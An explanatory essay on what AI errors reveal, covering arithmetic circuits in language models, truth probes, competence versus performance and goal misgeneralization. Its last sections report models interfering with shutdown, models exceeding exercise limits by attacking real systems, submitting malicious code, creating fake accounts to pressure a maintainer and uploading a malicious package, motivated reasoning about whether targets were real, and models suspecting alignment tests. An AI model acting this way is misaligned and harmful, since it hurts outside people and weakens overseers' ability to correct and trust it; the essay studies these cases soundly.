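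But if the models had ignored the units, they should have done worse than this. A model with no information about the units can't tell the last two types of sum apart. If it guessed 60% of the time that there was a carry, it would be right on 60% of the sums that had one and 40% of those that didn't. The two accuracies should add up to about 100%, however often it guessed a carry. Mistral's add up to 148% and Gemma's to 167%, so some information about the units must have reached the first digit.

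Baeumel and colleagues found similar evidence inside the models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each digit of the answer from a model's internal activity just before it wrote the first digit. The probes recovered the tens digit much better than the units digit, which they got right less than 24% of the time. The researchers took this as evidence that the models disregarded the units. But guessing would be right only about 10% of the time, so the activity may well have contained weak information about the units, which would fit the accuracies in the table.

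They also predicted that a model using this rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time for ordinary sums. This was close to three of the four measured accuracies, which were 97.1% and 98.0% for Gemma and 94.6% and 97.5% for Mistral. But the calculation treats all 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, more than any other total, so a model that guessed on those sums should be right 95% of the time overall. Most of the measured accuracies are higher than that, as we would expect if the models did better than guessing. The close match was partly luck, and the five sets of sums are much stronger evidence.

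Adding more numbers makes the carry harder to predict, because it can be larger than 1. The models' accuracy fell broadly as the rule implies when the researchers went from two numbers to eleven, but it was somewhat lower than predicted with eight or more. The researchers suggested that this was because models see few such long sums in training.

Llama-3-8B, the model that Nikankin and colleagues studied, got almost every sum in the table right. It writes three digits at once, so it doesn't have to write the first digit before computing the others. With six-digit numbers, however, it has to write the answer in two parts, and it had trouble with sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, where a carry starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds into the first part.

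Both accounts of addition in this one model may be right. The small rules describe how it produces a block of up to three digits, while the one-digit lookahead is how much of the next block it takes into account. Neither study would easily have led to the other's finding, because the first dealt with answers that fit in one block and the second with errors that appear between blocks. Baeumel and colleagues tested only models with about seven or eight billion weights, and left open whether larger ones look further ahead.

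### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, adds numbers. Single neurons in such models often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable substitute for part of the model. The substitute has 30 million "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognizable thing. The researchers then mapped how the features influenced one another as the model answered a question.

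For 36 + 59, "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a total near 92. The other worked out the last digit from a memorized fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

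When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They found no sign of this method in the model's internal activity. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to find its own way of doing it. Both the answer and Claude's explanation fit the school method, even though the model apparently didn't use it.

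The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in texts that contain no sums. In one, Claude had to complete a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal numbers its volumes from a base year of 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding a 9 and a 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. This supports the claim that the same feature produces answers in very different settings. We could hardly have learned this from seeing Claude get the year right.

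Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. The map describes the substitute model rather than Claude itself, so they had to check it by changing features in Claude. Even in the best cases, the map captures only a small part of what Claude does.

### Taking apart a network that gets everything right

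Researchers have produced their most complete explanations by studying networks that make almost no mistakes. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small transformers trained on modular addition, the kind of addition we do on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

The networks had learned to treat numbers as rotations. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is a turn of 270° and 5 is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn and another 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. The network combines the turns with identities from trigonometry, such as

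cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

To choose an answer, the network turns back by each candidate's angle and takes the cosine of the remaining angle. For 2, the remaining angle is 0°, and its cosine is 1, the highest possible value. For 3, the remaining angle is 30°, and its cosine is 0.87. On a clock with 113 positions, the correct answer would score less than 0.002 higher than its neighbours, so the network adds up the results of several rotations at different speeds. The researchers confirmed this explanation by examining the weights and removing parts of the calculation.

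Researchers did not need wrong answers to discover this, and the network's errors during training would have been misleading. These networks show grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones, then much later improves rapidly on the new ones. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation method developed gradually, before the sudden improvement. As *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains, the memorized answers interfered badly with the general method until the network removed them. Someone who judged the network by its mistakes in this period would have concluded that it had only memorized, when it had already learned much of the general rule.

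Different procedures can also lead a large language model to the same correct answer. If we ask Llama 3.1 8B which month comes six months after August, it answers February. The interpretability company Goodfire found that the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. Counting around a circle of months would have given the same answer. The model appears to use the same internal mechanism for several tasks that resemble addition.

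Modular addition is a real example of the problem with the sorting programs. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues called the rotation method the "clock" and found that networks can also learn a different method, the "pizza", and sometimes several methods at once. The pizza method places both numbers on a circle and works from the point halfway between them. Both methods can give the correct answer every time, so there may be no errors to tell them apart.

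Differences in a model's confidence between correct answers can also be evidence of its procedure. If the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint between them is the centre, which doesn't indicate any direction. A network that uses the midpoint on only one such circle should therefore be less certain about those sums, even when it gets them right, while the clock method should be unaffected.

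Whether these count as two procedures depends partly on how much detail we include. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that at a more abstract level the networks all use a single algorithm. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a model that writes the whole answer to an addition as one token can use several strategies, and how it learns to represent numbers depends on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts its weights during training.

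Ordinary addition has given similar results. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) explained how a one-layer network adds long numbers by handling the digits in parallel, and identified a rare kind of sum that the network handled badly. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a network that had no known way of failing, and verified its whole procedure, including the rare cases. This network is among those we understand best, so our understanding of it cannot rest mainly on its mistakes.

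### Using mistakes to test an explanation

Those who rely on errors can reply that these networks are tiny and do one task with a known mathematical structure. A large language model's mistakes can help researchers decide where to look inside it. Baeumel and colleagues started from the observation that models do badly when they add several numbers. Without that failure, they would have had little reason to check how much information a model has about the units digit when it writes the hundreds digit.

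Researchers can also disagree about what they find inside a large model, because two explanations can both account for most of its correct answers, just as two rules can. Kantamneni and Tegmark argued in 2025 that language models represent numbers on a kind of spiral and add them with the clock method. Nikankin and colleagues had found a large collection of small rules, and regarded earlier evidence of similar wave-like patterns as only a partial explanation. They also acknowledged that they had sorted neurons into types that made sense to people, which may not be the types that matter in the model's computation.

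Many experiments test such explanations by causing mistakes. When Nikankin and colleagues turned off the neurons for a pattern, the model began to fail on sums that fitted that pattern. In the test with the *Polymer* reference, the year changed specifically to 1998, not just to any wrong year. These mistakes are more informative than the ones a model makes by itself, because the researchers know what they changed and can predict the result.

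An explanation built from correct answers should also predict the mistakes that a model makes without any interference. We could test the two-path explanation of Claude's addition this way. If the estimate for 36 + 59 came out at 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85. A pupil who used the school method and forgot to carry would also write 85, so we could not tell from this mistake alone which procedure had produced it. But an estimate of 101 would lead to 105, which forgetting to carry never produces. For 41 + 32, which involves no carry, errors in the estimate could still produce 63 or 83. If a model that adds this way makes mistakes, many of its wrong answers should be off by exactly ten, in both directions, whether or not the sum involves a carry.

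## When does a mistake hide what a model knows?

A model may have learned the intended rule and still give a wrong answer because of how it is tested. Psychologists face the same problem with babies, who drop toys as if they didn't know that unsupported objects fall. But babies stare longer at a puppet show when an object floats than when it rests on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall and may drop toys only because they have poor control of their hands. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should make similar allowances for machines, because a machine can perform badly without lacking the underlying competence.

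Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that researchers often use this distinction to question a language model's successes but seldom to excuse its failures. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a similar double standard in tests of grammar. An adult who says "I swimmed yesterday" is still considered to know English, while a model may have to be nearly perfect to get the same credit.

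Repeating the question doesn't prevent this problem, because a test that hides something the model needs will hide it on every attempt. The resulting errors can be both systematic and confident.

### How a test can cause a mistake

A machine may receive different input from the people who judge it. A network reads every value in an image file, while people look at a screen through eyes that blur fine detail. This difference may explain why researchers can alter a picture of a cat so slightly that people see no change but a network classifies it as a dog, a result that led some to conclude that people and networks process images very differently. Firestone describes an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues in which the alterations had to fool networks that received the pictures through a simulated retina. The alterations that worked looked doglike to people too, and people who saw the pictures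 briefly also called them dogs.

Limits on a model's output can be just as misleading. Some networks confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list and cannot answer that the pattern only looks a bit like a crossword. When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from such labels, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance.

The form of the reply also matters for language models. In a study that Millière and Rathkopf review, Hu and Frank asked models which sentence was better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". The models often did better when Hu and Frank instead compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The persistent grammatical errors that Manna and colleagues found need another explanation, because their test already compared probabilities.

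A model may also make a mistake because it is allowed too little computation to work out the answer. Geiping and colleagues built a language model that can repeat part of its internal computation as often as the user allows. In one question, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Its weights did not change, so the first answer was a poor guide to what they could compute.

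Comparisons between language models and people can mislead if the two get different instructions. Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than models at matching subjects with verbs in sentences with nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen gave models a prompt with a few examples, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

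Processes inside a model can also interfere with one another. In the small networks that learned modular addition, memorized answers spoiled the results of a general method the networks had already learned. A bilingual child may similarly do badly on a vocabulary test in one language because words from the other interfere.

### Letters hidden inside tokens

Language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deflating Deflationism* that the cause is normally how models take in text. Software cuts each word into tokens and replaces each token with a number before the model processes it. "Strawberry" might become "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model receives three numbers that don't show the word's spelling. It can account for the two r's in "berry" only if it has learned from its training text how that token is spelled.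 Grzankowski and colleagues therefore compare the failure to a problem of perception rather than of thought.

This explains why a model might give a wrong number, but not which one it will give. McCoy and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 counted 29 letters as 30 because 30 is the more common number. If so, the mistake is good evidence that GPT-4 favors common numbers when the input doesn't settle its answer, but it reveals little about whether GPT-4 can count.

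A researcher could separate spelling from counting by putting spaces between the letters, so that each becomes its own token. If the model still miscounts, tokens are not the whole problem. Counting itself may well be part of it, since models have had trouble with other kinds of counting. Lewis and Mitchell found that models got worse at letter puzzles when the alphabet was in an unfamiliar order, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the new puzzles required counting places in the alphabet, which the models could not do reliably without running a program.

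### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested early-2025 models that reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n discs to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles involved swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

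Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens for an answer. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to about zero as the size increased. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems.

Some of the puzzles had no solution, so even a perfect solver would score zero on them. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, points out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticizes the use of unsolvable puzzles. But these puzzles can't explain the whole result, because the models already failed with three pairs, who can cross in 11 trips.

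Lawsen also objected that the answers were too long. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 discs needs about 41,000 tokens, and one for 13 needs about 82,000, which is over the limit. But most models failed before nine discs, which needs only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen accepted this and suggested that the models cut their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. A single output doesn't show how often this happened, but it would be easy to count unfinished answers separately from answers with a wrong move.

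Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always got it right, though there were too few trials for firm figures. The program is a standard exercise, so the models may have memorized it, but they evidently had the method in some form. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving models the algorithm did not help, which they saw as a further weakness. Together, the two results suggest that the models had trouble carrying out hundreds of steps, not finding the method.

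A sudden drop in accuracy doesn't require a sudden change in the model, either. Suppose a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99% of the time, however many discs there are. Its chance of completing the shortest solution without a mistake is 0.99 raised to the number of moves:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

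Lawsen gives a similar calculation for tokens, but doubts that it describes models that can adapt to their limits. The calculation also doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on larger puzzles. It fails for River Crossing too, where a model this accurate would complete 11 trips about 90% of the time, so the models may really have lacked a method for that puzzle.

*LEAD* (2026) can separate these explanations because it gives the model the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle and requires it to write down every move and the resulting position. If the model chooses a wrong move from a position it has recorded correctly, it has misapplied the strategy. If it chooses the right move but records the wrong position, it has lost track of the position.

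### Right answers behind wrong ones

Researchers can also look inside a model for a right answer that it doesn't give. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, did this with probes, simple classifiers like those Baeumel and colleagues used to read digits. They asked four Mistral and Llama models questions from ten datasets and marked each answer right or wrong. They then trained a probe to predict whether an answer was right from the model's internal activity at the answer's words, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

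On new trivia questions, the probe for Mistral-7B-Instruct gave a right answer a higher score than a wrong one 85% of the time, compared with 75% for the best method that used only the model's outputs.

Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. When they asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct answer, "Blaenavon", once. The probe chose "Blaenavon". The table compares ways of choosing an answer on trivia questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct usually got right and on those where it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but the right one at least once.

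| Way of choosing | Usually right | Usually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's most likely word at each step | 88% | 11% |
| One of the 30 answers at random | 83% | 15% |
| The most common of the 30 | 99% | 0% |
| The probe's choice | 89% | 53% |

The rise from 11% to 53% is less impressive than it looks, because when a model gives only two different answers, as with the Welsh towns, choosing between them at random will find the right one half the time. But a method that favoured rare answers, with no information about which were true, would do badly on the questions the model usually got right. Its two percentages should add up to no more than about 100, as they do in the first three rows. The probe's add up to 142, so it must have picked up information about which answers were correct.

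Over all the trivia questions, the probe raised accuracy from 63% to 71%. It could not help when all 30 answers were wrong. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore looked for right answers that a model almost never produces. They defined a model's knowledge of a question as

K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs,

where each pair contains a right answer and a wrong one, and the ranking is correct if the right answer gets the higher score. They calculated K once with scores based on the model's output probabilities and once with a probe's scores.

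On about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book, the probe's K was higher by an average of 40%, with a gap of 14% for the Llama model and 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had added those right answers by hand. The probe might favour any answer unlike the model's own, which they could test by also adding wrong answers that the model had never produced.

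### What the probes detect

If a model had a single internal signal for truth, a probe trained on one kind of question should work on others. Orgad and colleagues tested each probe on datasets it wasn't trained on. Most probes did better than chance, but they rarely did better than a method that used only output probabilities. The exceptions were mainly pairs of datasets that call for similar skills, such as recalling facts. They concluded that models have several truth signals, each tied to a skill. The probes may also have learned shortcuts, because a probe is itself a trained classifier and can rely on any feature that accompanies right answers in its training data.

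*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) suggests that this feature may be recall. It argues that the signals mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored information about the subject, not whether the answer is true. For example, a model may give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because it strongly associates him with the city. Its internal activity then resembles the activity behind a true statement, so a probe will have trouble detecting the error.

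A result from Orgad and colleagues fits this account. They trained probes to predict what kind of mistakes a model would make on a trivia question. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.84 to 0.90 at recognizing questions to which the model gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 at recognizing those to which it repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. Probes may therefore be least reliable for systematic errors.

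Even an accurate probe shows only that information is present. According to Yetman, an internal state represents something if it meets four conditions: it carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables reliable behaviour, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A street map carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but a walker doesn't use that information to navigate. To test the last three conditions, researchers would have to alter the activity that the probe reads and see whether the model's answers change to match.

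*Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) examines cases in which a model and a probe disagree. Asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, one model favoured "yes" while a probe on its internal activity favoured "no". The paper attributes many such mismatches to different pathways to a prediction, rather than to the model "knowing" its answer is false. If so, a mismatch alone doesn't show that the model knew the answer and hid it. The evidence of knowledge is somewhat stronger for Blaenavon, because the model produced that answer itself, though one correct answer in 30 could be a lucky guess.

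### Telling a limit from a wrong rule

Those who use errors as evidence can reply that a processing limit is also a fact about the system. Baeumel and colleagues found one such limit, the one-digit lookahead in addition, by studying mistakes. People have similar limits. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues note that early or smaller language models often did the same. The mistake is a poor guide to what people know about the Bible, but it shows how loosely they match a question to what they remember.

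Limits and wrong rules also predict different errors, and researchers can remove them in different ways:

| Cause of the errors | Where they should be most common | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens hide the letters | Words whose spelling the model has rarely seen | Spaces between the letters |
| Too little working space | Problems with many steps | More room for reasoning, or a tool |
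| Unclear instructions | Unfamiliar kinds of task | A clearer request or a few examples |
| A wrong rule | Conflict items, even short and clear ones | Training on conflict items |

A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column will answer 67 to 80 − 27, even with more paper for working. If a model's error persists when it is given a different format, more working space and clearer instructions, a wrong rule becomes a much better explanation.

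Some of these changes can improve a model's answers without showing that it already knew the rule. Examples in a prompt may teach the model a rule it did not have. A tool may do the task the researcher wanted to test. A model that writes a program to count letters has understood the question and found a method, but the program does the counting. More working space adds no new information, so an improvement is better evidence that the model already had what it needed. Even then, the model may still follow a faulty rule whenever it has to answer quickly.

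Some failures persist under fair conditions. Firestone cites nine convolutional networks that Kim, Ricci and Serre trained on simple visual puzzles. The networks learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but they stayed at or near chance when they had to judge whether two shapes were the same. The pictures were plain, and people and networks chose between the same two answers. On one of these puzzles, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not clearly above chance after a million. Firestone concludes that these networks lacked the competence. Kim and colleagues blamed the networks' design, so here the missing competence was itself a processing limit.

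## What does misbehaviour reveal about an AI system's goals?

An AI system that acts, for example by playing a game or operating a computer, may fail because it lacks the skill to do what its designers intended, or because it skilfully does something else. The second kind of failure is better evidence of the goals the system has learned, because poor skill does not explain it. A goal here is an outcome that the system's actions tend to bring about across a range of situations.

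### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must collect a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they led to a reward. The agent was rewarded only for collecting the coin, which in training was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

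The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level. A coin in the middle of a level is a conflict item, because "get the coin" and "get to the end" call for different actions there.

Langosco and colleagues counted agents that died or got stuck separately from agents that missed the coin but reached the end. An agent that falls into lava could have been heading for the coin or the wall, so its death is little evidence of which goal it had. But an agent that gets past every obstacle and also passes the coin evidently has the skill to collect it.

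In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end still got the coin in 59% of levels where the researchers had moved it. These successes are weak evidence that the agent was looking for the coin, because the coin was often in its way. A baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time, and the small difference could be because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

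Suppose two agents are equally skilled and never die. One looks for the coin and gets it in 95% of levels, while the other heads for the wall and runs into the coin in 59%. If we don't know which agent we are watching, each coin it collects raises the odds that it is looking for the coin by a factor of only 1.6 (0.95/0.59), while each coin it misses raises the odds that it is heading for the wall by a factor of 8.2 (0.41/0.05).

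Missing the coin doesn't show what the agent was aiming for instead. It may have learned to reach the wall, move right, or get as far as possible from where it started, all of which produce the same run in an ordinary level. If a level started at the right-hand end, an agent that always moved right would stay where it was, while one that got as far as possible from the start would run left. Or the agent may have learned only a set of reactions to what was on the screen, much as Llama3-8B did arithmetic with many small rules.

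Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. The more varied the levels, the less often the agents ran past the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports a replication in which putting the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level was enough to produce an agent that could find coins anywhere. The agent found them even in parts of the level where it had never seen one, so it had not just learned to search the end.

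This result shows that such agents can learn the intended goal when the training data separate it from the alternatives. The new training produced a different agent, so the result doesn't show which of the other goals the original agent had.

### Do models resist being shut down?

Language models receive their tasks in words, so what looks like a wrong goal may come from an unclear instruction. Graham and colleagues describe a dispute about this. Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of problems and told them to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often interfered with the shutdown instead of letting it interrupt their work, which looks like self-preservation.

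Rajamanoharan and Nanda proposed a different explanation in 2025. The prompt asked the models to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing, and it did not make clear which took priority. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance largely disappeared.

A model with a strong and stable goal of staying on should have kept interfering, so the result is good evidence against such a goal. It doesn't rule out a weaker preference for staying on that a firm instruction can override, or a tendency to put the task first when instructions conflict. That tendency matters because people often give unclear instructions.

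Another experiment could schedule the shutdown for after the last problem. A model that interferes only to finish its work would then have no reason to interfere, but a model that seeks to stay on would still have one.

Graham and colleagues suggest that the models resolved the ambiguity differently from one sample to the next. If so, even frequent interference would not be evidence of a stable goal. Similarly, if a narrowly trained model describes itself in five incompatible ways, one answer does not reveal its identity.

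### Telling the model that its target is real

In 2026, researchers used the same approach on much more serious misbehaviour. They replayed incidents from the point where a model went wrong, changed something the model had been told, and checked whether it still did the same thing.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, on a "capture the flag" challenge, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The testers had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations.

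In the worst case, the AI system submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this. When a run becomes too long for a model to process at once, software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then let the model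 continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions. They also asked it direct questions about the situation.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

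These replays rule out the simplest explanation, that Mythos 5 attacked only because it had too little evidence that the maintainer was real. They are also evidence against a goal of attacking for its own sake, because explicitly prohibiting the attack usually prevented it. Mythos 5 may have given little weight to the harm to outsiders unless someone explicitly ruled out the attack. Or it may have judged the situation differently while working on the task than when answering questions. It may also have suspected, correctly, that the replay was a simulation. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it suspected a simulation too often, but they thought this problem was small for Mythos 5.

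### Bad arguments that all point the same way

Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", most likely to complete its task. For example, the software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, from which Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. But a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file, so it does not favour either explanation. Every argument the researchers judged clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model they tested.

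This pattern is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was a person, so a model could find good arguments for that conclusion and needed bad ones mainly to deny it. A model that denied it more often would therefore use more bad arguments, whatever led it to do so.

Anthropic had better evidence from its own tests, in which models had broken into outside systems. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In July, the company thought the break-ins were mostly operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

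In one of these incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, but during the run Mythos 5 had clearly treated the evidence as real in only 1% of cases.

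The comparison is not quite fair, because the copies had to answer a question that the original often ignored. But the original attributed the evidence to the simulation in 72% of cases, so it usually misread the evidence rather than just overlooking it. Lack of ability is a poor explanation, as it was for the agent that ran past the coin, because the same model could recognise the evidence when it saw it separately.

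### Similar attacks for different reasons

Anthropic also replayed an incident involving an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Its exercise concerned a fictional company, but it found a real company with almost the same name, broke into its systems and downloaded users' data. Unlike Mythos 5, it acknowledged that its target was real. Anthropic tried adding different kinds of information to both runs:

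| Model | Added information | Acted against the target without it | Acted against the target with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | about 45% | about 45% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a years-old business | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A firmer note from the user prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |

Evidence that the target was real made no clear difference to either model. This is unsurprising for Opus 4.7, which already said that the company was real. Information about permission made a large difference to Opus 4.7, which fits the explanation that it assumed the company had agreed to take part in the exercise. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time.

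But Opus 4.7 may not have considered permission at all until someone asked. In replays, its reasoning included questions about who owned the system or whether it had authorisation only 1.5% of the time. When Anthropic later asked who had granted permission, the model always conceded that it had none. A model that had never thought about permission might also stop when it saw a notice, so the replays don't show whether Opus 4.7 wrongly assumed it had permission or never considered the question.

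Signs that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. Just before it committed to uploading the package, these signs raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. A plain statement that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

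This seems to conflict with the UK replays, in which Mythos 5 kept attacking regardless of what the summary said about the maintainer. The results may differ partly because of where the information appeared. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to interact only with systems named in its task, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if there were three turns in between. The UK researchers put their information in a summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns, compared with only five in Anthropic's main replays of the upload, so the information's effect had more time to fade.

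A tendency to continue whatever it has already started could explain much of Mythos 5's behaviour. This tendency also limits what a replay can show. A replay that begins halfway through an attack keeps the earlier steps, so it can't show whether the model would have started the attack if it had had better information.

Good behaviour in an incident can be misleading too. A third model, which Anthropic had built for internal research, broke into outside systems but stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each set of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. But if the same reasoning kept leading it to continue, the chance could be much lower. Anthropic did not know which was more likely.

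The real company's name mattered, because the model never backed off when Anthropic replaced it with a fictitious one. When Anthropic let the model give up without penalty if the exercise was broken, the model always gave up within four turns of finding that its original target had gone offline. This is hard to reconcile with a goal of breaking into systems, and suggests that the model attacked partly because it had no acceptable way to stop.

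Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that a model was pursuing a goal beyond its assigned task. The incidents differ from CoinRun, where the agent was heading for the wrong place. These models were trying to find the flag, as the exercises intended, but did not respect the limits on how to do it.

### When good behaviour is weak evidence

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated exercises in which a model could attack an outsider. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and, when it did not, the main reason it gave.

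| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
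| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be difficult or found that it was. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead. Like a clumsy failure, restraint that comes from lack of skill provides little evidence about a system's goals.

The newer Anthropic models gave better reasons, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models had become safer or just better at recognising tests.

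Suspicion of being evaluated has become very common among AI systems. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

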